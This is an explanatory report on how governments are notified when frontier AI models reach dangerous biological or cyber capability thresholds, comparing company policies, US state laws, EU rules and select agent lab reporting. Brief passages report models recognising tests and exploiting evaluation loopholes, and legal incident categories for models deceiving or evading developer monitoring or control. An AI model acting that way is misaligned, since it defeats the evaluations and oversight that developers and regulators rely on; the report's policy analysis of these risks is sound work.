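# What government notification at dangerous AI capability thresholds can realistically achieve

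## What is a capability threshold notice, and what is it for?

A capability threshold notice, or threshold notice for short, is a message to a government that an AI model can now do, or may now be able to do, something dangerous. The usual examples are helping someone make a biological weapon and breaking into computer systems. Unlike an incident report, a threshold notice can be sent before anything has gone wrong.

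The idea grew out of policies that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, wrote for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025). Most follow an "if-then" pattern, in which a model with capability X must have safeguards Y in place. Some also include a promise to tell the authorities. Google DeepMind promised to share information with governments when a model reaches one of the company's critical levels. Anthropic once made a similar promise about the US government, but the governance measures in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* do not include one. A few laws, including California's, have since made parts of these policies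 mandatory.

### Thresholds and the tests behind them

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a government is supposed to act differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one of Anthropic's definitions, in which a threshold is "a prespecified level of AI capability" that signals more risk under the existing safeguards and a need for better ones. Prespecifying the level matters because the company sets it before knowing which model will reach it, and so before it has a finished product to protect.

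The companies largely agree on a threshold for biological risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, found slight variations on one core threshold, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. Much of this wording is open to interpretation. The Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about what counts as "significantly". Developers also use different baselines for the comparison. In May 2025 Anthropic measured its models against what people could find online in 2023, while OpenAI used the tools of 2021. A company that compared each new model with whatever was available that month might never see a large step, even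 if the total increase across its models was large.

Developers run capability evaluations to find out how close a model is to a threshold. The simplest are sets of questions. In others, the model plans and carries out a multi-step task by itself, or specialists try to get dangerous help from it. In an uplift study, people without training attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare the results. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-step biology tasks that major AI firms already use before release, models matched or exceeded experts on some of the tasks. This does not necessarily mean they crossed a threshold, because an attacker would also need a laboratory, materials and some manual skill. The Forum therefore advises developers to base their decisions on accumulated evidence, and admits that nobody yet knows which combination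 of evidence is enough.

In the same 2025 evaluation, Anthropic described the cyber capability as "the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". A typical test gives the model flawed software in a sealed-off computer environment and checks whether it can find and exploit the flaw. This is easier to score than a biology test because the break-in either works or fails. How well success in the test predicts success against a defended hospital or power grid is again a matter of judgement.

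### Four triggers

Any duty to report needs a trigger, which can be a capability, an amount of training computation, an incident or a date. These triggers differ mainly in when anyone can first observe them, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls "determination time".

Training computation is the earliest available measure. Developers estimate it for their own budgets before training begins, so a government can learn that a large model is coming before it exists. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, used 10^26, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. But training computation is a weak guide to what a model will be able to do, and a fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026)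 cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slowest of these rates, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need a ninth of that in two years, about 1.1 × 10^25, so a developer could train a model with that ability without having to report it under a 10^26 threshold. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that computation works best as an easily applied first filter to identify developers who deserve a closer look.

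A capability trigger is tied to the danger itself and can take effect before anyone is harmed. It involves some delay, because developers can forecast a model's capabilities but can't measure them until there is a model to test. Even then, tests reveal only the capabilities they look for and the model displays. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. The developer also usually does the measuring. Bommasani and colleagues note that where companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, the result can be "null compliance", in which nearly all of them conclude that it does not.

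Incidents are the easiest trigger to defend to a sceptic, because something has already happened. Incident reports also catch harms that nobody thought to test for, but they come too late to prevent the first harm of its kind. That delay is tolerable for faults that cause many small accidents, from which everyone can learn, but much less so for a pandemic. Reports of near misses would help, but collections of AI incidents have mostly lacked them. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examined it, but these covered tangible harms from systems already in use, not near misses or anticipated risks.

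A calendar trigger requires periodic reports whether or not anything has happened. Anthropic, for example, commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with a cut-off date at most 30 days before publication, though these reports are for the public and a threshold notice would go to a government. With a calendar trigger, nobody has to declare an alarm before a report is written, and a series of reports can show an ability building up before it reaches any threshold. But if nothing else applied, a model that entered use the day after one cut-off could wait about seven months to appear in a report. Anthropic narrows this gap with extra analyses. One is due within 30 days of the company determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, so it depends on the kind of judgement that a calendar trigger avoids.

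Each trigger misses some cases, so a rule can combine several. The EU's AI Act starts with a threshold for training computation but also lets the regulator consider capability evaluations and the number of users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a model below the threshold.

### The chain from test to action

For a threshold notice to prevent or soften a harm, six things have to happen in order:

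1. The developer tests the model for the dangerous capability.
2. The developer judges that the model has crossed the threshold, or that it cannot rule this out.
3. The developer reports this to the government.
4. The receiver, meaning the government office to which the notice goes, reads it in time.
5. The receiver understands what it means.
6. The receiver acts, or gets someone with the necessary power to act.

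Each of these can fail in ordinary ways. On the developer's side, testing may be narrow. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that evaluates AI models, observes that outside evaluators' access varies between companies and that companies often define the scope of the testing themselves. The judgement that a model has crossed a threshold depends on how the developer interprets words like "significantly". Developers may also fail to report when they are required to. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory systems, such as those for adverse reactions to vaccines. On the government's side, Kolt and colleagues say the recipient needs the ability to keep secrets, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. They call this combination a new "muscle"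 that governments will have to develop.

Suppose each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, a figure invented for illustration. The whole chain then succeeds about 26% of the time (0.8^6). For the whole chain to succeed 80% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 96% of the time. Even if five steps each succeed 95% of the time, a last step that succeeds only 30% of the time brings the total down to about 23%, slightly worse than six steps at 80%.

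Multiplying the six rates to get 26% assumes that the steps are independent, which they may not be. A company that tests thoroughly is probably also one that reports candidly, so successes may cluster. If all six steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would hold 80% of the time. Dependence can also lower the rate. For example, if developers report frankly only to an office too weak to trouble them, success at the third step goes with failure at the sixth. In the worst case the chain never holds, because six failure rates of 20% add up to more than 100% and can therefore cover every case. The invented 80% figure is thus compatible with an overall success rate anywhere from 0 to 80%. (If 80% instead means the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, then 26% is exact.) These figures leave out other ways a government might find out, such as its own testing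 or an employee who speaks up.

### What a notice is for

Advocates of threshold notices have four purposes in mind, and these do not all need the same things from the chain.

The most obvious purpose of a notice is to give defenders lead time. Zhang and colleagues argue that advance warning that a model is approaching a dangerous level gives regulators time to prepare for incidents. In cybersecurity, defenders could use the weeks before release to fix the kinds of flaw that the model is good at finding. It is less clear how a few weeks would help in biology, where many defences take far longer to build.

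A notice can also give a government grounds to intervene. Kolt and colleagues imagine national security experts who receive a report of new cyber or biological capabilities and respond by proposing further evaluations or other measures. Officials who wanted to question a release would have little evidence to cite without such a report, though they would also need the power to intervene.

A notice also records what a company knew and when it knew it, which matters if harm follows and the company says it was surprised. The record may also influence companies before any harm occurs. Kolt and colleagues suggest that mandatory reporting of safety evaluations could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. Critics reply that disclosure can become a substitute for change, which Bommasani and colleagues discuss as "transparency washing". That criticism is a strong one if nobody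 ever consults the record.

The last purpose is to help companies learn from each other's discoveries. Models from different developers often share weaknesses, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards will frequently defeat another's. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers receive safety information only if they contribute some, and that commercially sensitive details about how a company builds its models go only to governments. Other companies can't learn from a notice if the official who receives it doesn't share it, so some proposals add a clearinghouse to pass the information on.

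A notice provides lead time or enables intervention only if all six steps succeed. Creating a record requires only the developer's three steps and safe storage for the file, which happens 51% of the time under the invented numbers. A notice can therefore be useful as evidence even if it fails as a warning, so whether notification "works" depends on which purpose is meant.

### Could a government miss a dangerous model altogether?

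The strongest argument for reporting is that without it a government might not know that a dangerous model exists. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that without visibility into AI development, a company could train and release such a model before any official had heard of it. Companies train models on private computers and own the evaluation results. By the time the danger becomes public, it may be too late to withdraw the model. Running a frontier model takes only a few specialised chips, compared with the 10,000 to 100,000 that Barnett says training may take, and nobody can verify that every copy is gone.

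This argument is very convincing for a model that a company uses only internally, because outsiders have nothing to test. It is weaker for a public release, because government testers, academics and rival firms can all examine the product from that day on, and companies sometimes publish the news themselves. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a weapons threshold. Even so, defenders who find out on release day have no lead time. Barnett also accepts that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and translate poorly into levels of risk, and a developer cannot report a capability it has not noticed. The argument shows that governments need to see inside AI companies, but not that a threshold notice lets them see enough.

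### Why compare AI with biosecurity?

Threshold notices for AI are fairly new, but they address a problem similar to one in biosecurity, the long-standing effort to keep dangerous organisms from causing harm through theft or misuse. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) points out that in both fields governments have less expertise than they need, the science moves fast, the risks are hard to forecast, and danger can arise during research, before there is any product. Both fields are also dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can help or harm people. The worst outcomes are rare and very severe, so regulators cannot simply learn from frequent accidents.

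Capability threshold notices most closely resemble biosafety reporting in who makes the judgment. US policies on dual use research of concern (life science research that someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm) ask scientists whether it is "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment will produce a more infectious pathogen, as *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recounts. The scientists who answer have the most to lose from a yes, but they also know the most about the work. In *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a practitioner recalls that the earliest warning signs came from scientists, such as a graduate student who noticed an unexpected pattern, and never from official lists. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes joining the two systems through a registry of AI-related biological incidents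 and near misses that builds on existing biosafety reporting.

The comparison also fits badly in other ways. Pathogens are physical, and US law lists the dangerous ones as select agents, a group of 80-odd pathogens and toxins whose possession requires registration, inspection and reporting. An inspector can count vials in a freezer, and a laboratory that loses its registration must stop work with the agent at once. A model is a file, and ordinary training leaves many copies of it on many machines. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte. Models also change from month to month, and the rules change with them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

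The select agent list is therefore a poor guide to how well a developer will judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, though it is a fair guide to how institutions behave once an event is clearly reportable. An AI model with unknown abilities is more like an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, one that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent. Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that a fixed list cannot capture such organisms, and that even informed experts disagree about the danger of one that does not yet exist. AI should be easier in two respects. About 300 entities held select agent registrations in 2016, whereas a dozen companies had frontier safety policies at the end of 2025. And once a model exists, an outsider with access can rerun the developer's test on it, which is much safer than repeating an experiment on a dangerous virus.

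## Who must tell which government what, as of December 2026?

A frontier developer whose model crosses a capability threshold in December 2026 usually has no legal duty to tell a government about it, though it must report many other things. California and the European Union have reporting laws in force, and New York and Illinois will join them in January 2027. Duties under these laws mostly begin when a developer uses a certain amount of computation, something goes wrong, a reporting date arrives or a model goes on sale. The US federal government has a scheme based on a capability threshold, but it is voluntary.

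### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It became a model for the other two states. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Because the aim is to build up evidence for later policy, the law is better suited to creating a record than to warning the government of danger.

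All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Some duties fall only on "large" developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws also share the idea of a "critical safety incident". In the copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the term covers four kinds of event:

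- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and death or injury results.
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
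- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat this list almost word for word. They differ from California's law mainly in their deadlines and in who must be notified.

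| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours after the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
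| Receiver | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Summaries of risks from internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule that the agency accepts |
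| Statement of ownership (large developers) | None | Every two years | Every year |

California's 15-day deadline is five times as long as New York's, and the real difference may be greater because SB 53 does not define "discovering" an incident. A company could investigate a suspicion for weeks before the 15 days begin, whereas in the other two states a reasonable belief is enough. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's deadline one of several marked departures from California's law. Once New York's deadline applies, it will probably determine when a government first hears of an incident, because the state's law covers any frontier model that operates even partly there, though California's officials could still hear 12 days later.

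The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is less clear than the deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin in January 2028. The Act gives that date for the published safety framework and the independent audits, but its section on incidents has no start date. This suggests that reporting begins at the start of 2027, when the Act as a whole takes effect.

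An incident report can be very short. The states' forms call for the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Nobody has to attach test results or give officials access to the model.

Most of the listed incidents also aren't reportable until someone is hurt. Suppose a criminal group copies the weights of a model that can help make biological weapons, and the developer notices the next morning. Under the weights provision, the developer has nothing to report until the theft leads to a death or an injury. The 24-hour rule doesn't clearly help, since it applies to events that already count as critical safety incidents. The law therefore may not require a warning in the days just after a theft, when it would be most useful.

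New York's legislature originally passed a broader version. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that a "safety incident" in that version included an event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to the weights. National Law Review lists other examples, including the critical failure of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model. That version was much closer to a threshold notice, because it covered harm that might still happen. The legislature replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it follows California's narrower list.

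The deception provision comes closer to a threshold notice than any other part of the current laws. It requires no injury, and an event qualifies only if it demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. But it covers a model's deceptive behavior rather than its capabilities, so it doesn't require a report when a model openly helps its testers design a pathogen.

The three laws address capability thresholds through publication requirements. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they define thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and assess models against them. Before or when they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. None of the laws requires developers to tell the government when a model crosses one of their thresholds. This fits badly with the legislature's reasoning in SB 53, which presents incident reporting as a way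 for the government to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge", because a capability can emerge long before there is an incident.

The quarterly summaries fill some of this gap. Developers send them to the state in confidence, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so officials could learn about a model that the public has never seen. But the summaries only have to cover catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use", such as a model escaping its developer's oversight. The main biological danger is that members of the public will misuse a model once they can access it. A developer could reasonably argue that this risk belongs in the pre-release assessment, not the quarterly summary.

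### The European Union

The EU comes closest to a binding duty based on capability. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching "high-impact capabilities", or of the provider learning that it will. The AI Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.

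In practice, the rule depends on computation. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. When the Commission explained the rule in July 2025, computation was the only measure that could trigger the notice. The definition is also relative, so a model qualifies if it matches the leading models, whether or not it can do anything dangerous. A model that falls behind them may no longer qualify, even though it is as dangerous as before.

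The Commission expects developers to estimate their computation before a large training run and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold, so the notice can arrive months before the model exists. The notice includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer reached it. An official can infer from a figure such as 2.3 × 10^25 that a company is training a large model, but not what the model will be able to do with a virus.

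A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite its size. The Commission does not accept the argument that good safeguards have removed the risk, because a model with safeguards still needs continuing assessment. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about.

More detailed duties apply after this first notice. The AI Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds detail by setting out what companies that sign it will send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

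| Trigger | What the developer sends | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation above 10^25 operations, reached or foreseen (AI Act) | An estimate of the computation and the method behind it | Two weeks |
| The company adopts or updates its safety framework (Code) | The full framework, with forecasts of when its models will reach higher risk tiers | Five business days after internal approval |
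| A model goes on the market (Code) | A Model Report, with test results and the case for accepting the risk | The same day, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report arrives first and the AI Office accepts the company's good faith |
| The case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because the model's capabilities have changed materially (Code) | An updated Model Report | A "reasonable" time to complete it, then five business days |
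| Six months pass, for a company's most capable models (Code) | An updated Model Report | Every six months, with exceptions |
| A serious incident (AI Act and Code) | An initial report, then updates every four weeks and a final report | 2 to 15 days for the initial report, depending on the harm |

The forecasts in the second row are the closest any current rule comes to an advance threshold notice. Companies that sign the Code define tiers of risk for each major danger, based largely on what a model can do. They must estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached. They have to approve the framework containing these estimates within four weeks of sending the computation notice, so the AI Office should have it about a week after approval, perhaps while the model is still in training. But the estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and a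 range of several years would not help anyone prepare.

A Model Report is far more informative than an American incident report. It contains all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can look at some of the evidence themselves. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. But a company can comply by sending the report on the day it releases the model, which gives the AI Office no time to study it beforehand.

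The Code also treats theft more sensibly than the American state laws do. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody has been hurt. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A suspicion with "reasonable likelihood" is enough to require a report.

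The Code's drafters estimate that its safety chapter will apply to 5 to 15 companies at a time, a figure cited by the think tank interface. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act and report its measures to the AI Office, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

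### The US federal government

The federal government once had a mandatory reporting rule. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the states' figure of 10^26 operations matches the one in the order.

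The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its ability to do dangerous things, such as making it much easier for non-experts to create a biological weapon. But it left the technical definition to the Commerce Department, and until the department wrote one, the amount of computation determined who had to report. The EU later adopted a similar arrangement, in which the law names a capability and uses a computation threshold as a proxy for it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

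By contrast, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses a capability threshold but doesn't require anyone to report. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

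The order also called for a voluntary framework, whose details the administration has not made public. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose some of these partners together, aiming to make critical infrastructure more secure.

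Defenders could have more than a month to fix vulnerable software, because the 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model and the public release may come later. But 30 days is a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a company could offer two days and still be taking part.

Under this arrangement, the government sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, whereas under the state laws and the EU Code each company does both for its own models. This removes the obvious conflict of interest, but a developer may not know where the threshold is. A company that never asks could train a covered frontier model without realising it, and a duty to report crossing a secret threshold would be hard to enforce.

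The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon falls outside it unless it is also good at breaking into computers. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That list doesn't include a simple duty to notify, but the order doesn't create one. The government has other powers over AI companies, including the export controls it used the same month.

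### What the companies promise

Companies have made promises that refer directly to capability thresholds, and these could in principle fill the gap. How useful the promises are depends on their verbs and conditions.

Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind will "aim to share" information with the appropriate authorities if a model has reached one of the company's critical capability levels and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This applies where sharing would help the development of safe AI. The company therefore doesn't have to tell a government that a model has crossed the threshold if it judges its safeguards good enough. The European Commission refuses to accept that reason for not notifying. Even if the company finds a material risk, "aim to" leaves it free not to share.

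Anthropic used to make a firmer promise, tied to a definite threshold. In its October 2024 policy, it wrote that it "will notify" a relevant part of the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard ones at the time. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the condition was met. The July 2026 version of the policy no longer includes this promise among its governance measures.

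OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 emphasised publishing results and involving outside evaluators, but did not commit the company to notify a government when a model reached a given capability level. xAI's policy of August 2025 committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately if it learned of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event. This commitment is useful, but it depends on an emergency rather than on what a model can do.

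At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including these four, also promised to share information "as appropriate" with trusted actors, such as their home governments, when it was too sensitive to publish. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves each company to decide what to send and when.

The wording of such promises has mattered more since January 2026. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, as do the New York and Illinois laws. If a company promises in its framework under these laws that it "will notify" the government when a model crosses a threshold, breaking that promise could violate state law. States therefore get a binding threshold notice without having to write one themselves, but companies also have a reason to promise less. It is hard to show that a company broke a promise to "aim to share". A company can also drop a promise altogether,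 though if the change is material, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

The incentive exists, though there is no evidence that it is why Anthropic's promise disappeared. A legislature that wants threshold notices would do better to require them directly than to hope companies will volunteer for a legal obligation their competitors don't have.

### Britain and China

Britain has no law requiring frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities. The government's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies, so it can do this only if a company hands over its model. Testing lets the government measure a capability itself, which is better than relying on the company's description.

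China's mandatory notifications are triggered by a service's public launch or a cybersecurity incident, not by what a model could do if misused. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Much of the assessment concerns unlawful content, including political content. Separate rules that took effect in November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours.

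### What happens when a model crosses a threshold?

Some binding rules depend at least partly on capability, but none plainly requires anyone to tell a government when a model becomes able to do some specified dangerous thing. The legal condition in the EU's AI Act is a capability, though the Act uses computation as a proxy for it. Companies that sign the Code must update a Model Report when a material change in capabilities undermines their case for accepting the risk. The American deception provision can apply before anyone is hurt.

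Lawmakers had some reason to avoid a capability threshold. A regulator can check a computation estimate against a company's records, and a date or a death is rarely in dispute, but a company could argue for months about whether its model "significantly" helps a novice. That is a reason to write the duty carefully, perhaps by tying it to a named test and score, rather than to omit it. The voluntary federal scheme shows that a government is willing to define such a threshold.

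A hypothetical example shows how much the gap matters. Suppose that in early March 2027 a large Californian developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives untrained people significant help in making a biological weapon. The company has signed the EU Code and plans to release the model with safeguards in early June. It follows every rule but gives governments no information beyond what the rules require.

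No state receives an incident report in March, because nobody has been hurt and the model has deceived no one. The company sends its quarterly summaries on time, but they cover internal use, and the company regards this as a risk from outside users. The federal scheme covers only cyber capabilities. The European Commission has known about the model since before training began, but it has only a figure for computation and a forecast that some model of this kind would arrive at about this time. If the company's framework anticipated the capability well, the discovery may not require an update to it, so a company that planned ahead can have less to report.

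The Model Report is the first document that has to describe the capability to any of these governments. It can arrive in Brussels on the day of release, about three months after the company learned of the capability. The public summaries that the American states require can appear the same day.

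## How well did reporting work at laboratories registered to hold dangerous pathogens?

Reporting at registered laboratories worked fairly well for accidents that staff noticed. It failed when a laboratory wrongly believed its material was harmless, and in at least one case a university kept quiet about an infection for about a year. Most of the evidence comes from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program under laws Congress passed in 2002 in response to the 2001 anthrax attacks.

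### From the list to the report

The program is based on a published list, which includes the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. A laboratory that holds Ebola virus does not have to decide whether its work is dangerous enough for the program to apply, because the virus is on the list.

Any institution that wants to keep a listed agent must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. Its application lists the agents, the rooms, the people who will have access and the work they plan to do, and inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate. The institution usually has to renew its registration every three years and needs approval for changes in between. The program had 230 registered entities at the end of 2024, a little over a third of them academic. It approved 960 changes that year, and more than half altered the description of the work. CDC therefore has fairly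 current information about what each laboratory is doing before anything goes wrong.

The FBI checks the records of everyone who applies for access to the agents. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. That year, the FBI identified 18 applicants whom the law bars from access, most often because of immigration status or a criminal conviction. Each institution also appoints a Responsible Official, who answers to the program for the institution's compliance. Under current federal regulations (eCFR), an institution that loses this official must report this immediately and can keep its agents only if it appoints another approved person.

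Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024. They can arrive unannounced, and they look at safety, security and records. Laboratories also need permission in advance for some activities, including moving an agent between institutions and a few kinds of experiment, such as making certain agents resistant to a drug. The program received two requests for restricted experiments in 2024 and approved both.

Laboratories must report thefts, losses and releases. A theft is an unauthorised taking of an agent, a loss is a failure to account for one, and a release is an escape from primary containment or an exposure of someone at work. The laboratory must notify the program immediately, which means within 24 hours according to *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), a study by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). A phone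 call or an email is enough. The first notice gives the agent, time, place and estimated quantity, and for a release, the number of people who may have been exposed. A laboratory should send a notice even if it is unsure whether anything happened.

A complete form is due within seven calendar days of the discovery, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. The form adds evidence such as access logs and the results of any internal investigation. Because the initial report has a separate deadline, laboratories don't have to finish an investigation before they report. California's AI law has a single deadline of 15 days for most incidents.

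CDC then works out whether the event happened and how much risk it posed, and it may visit the laboratory. If it confirms the event, it writes to the laboratory with its findings and keeps the case open until the laboratory has dealt with them. It passes reports of thefts, losses and other security matters to the FBI. For serious violations, it can suspend or revoke the laboratory's registration, or refer the laboratory to the inspector general for a possible fine.

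### What the reports contain

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. A "release" can be as small as a needlestick or a scratch from an infected animal. Registered laboratories sent 83 of the release reports. The other 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as diagnostic laboratories that find an agent in a specimen. At registered laboratories, 69 people received medical checks or treatment that year, and nobody at any laboratory fell ill. In 2023 the program received 215 release reports, and one worker fell ill.

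Loss reports are usually less alarming than they sound. The program traced all eight reports in 2023 and eight of the nine in 2024 to record keeping. In the ninth case, the laboratory found the missing material. The nine reports from 2024 also make up most of the 14 matters that the program passed to the FBI that year. The others were two discoveries of agents outside their registered space or missing from the inventory, a trespasser, a suspected phishing email and a former employee connected with a loss.

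Earlier years were similar. The program's annual reports to Congress for 2003 to 2012, which CDC (2017) released in response to a freedom of information request, describe 113 possible losses. Only one was confirmed, though a few cases were still open when the reports went to Congress. In the confirmed case, a courier had apparently damaged the package and thrown it away. Some of the other cases involved infected mice that their cage mates had probably eaten, and one was a shipment delayed by a hurricane. The FBI tracked another missing shipment to Belgium, where it had been incinerated. It contained plague bacteria meant for a military pathology institute, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation’s High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007).

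A high rate of false alarms is not a fault in itself, because a system that received only confirmed losses would probably be missing real ones. Loss reports arise because laboratories keep inventories and have to explain any difference between their records and what is in the freezer.

The quality of the early reports is a bigger concern. Insurance Journal described a worker who wore a laboratory coat and gloves, rather than the required pressure suit, to clean up broken glass and a virus that was a potential biological weapon. The report did not mention whether the worker became ill. CDC later revised the reporting form, and the version approved in October 2017 has clearer definitions and more fields for the type of release and exposure.

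The program rarely uses its strongest powers. It revoked one registration in 2023. In 2024 it suspended or revoked none, and referred one institution to the Department of Agriculture's investigators over its inventory and records. The program treats the small number of problems as evidence that most laboratories comply. That may be true, but the number of problems found depends on how much the inspectors can see. The program also prefers to negotiate. A laboratory with serious failings can volunteer for a corrective action plan, under which CDC or the Agriculture Department monitors its progress in fixing them. If it declines, it normally has 30 days to fix the problems before it risks suspension.

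More recent figures cover only the inspection reports. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 of these in 2025 and found two problems that needed urgent action. A lapse in federal funding limited its work for 43 days that autumn and made 19 of the reports late.

### Did danger rise, or only reporting?

Reports rose from about 21 a year in the program's first four years to roughly 250 a year by 2010, but confirmed releases did not rise with them. The program nearly always confirmed a release because a person or animal had become ill.

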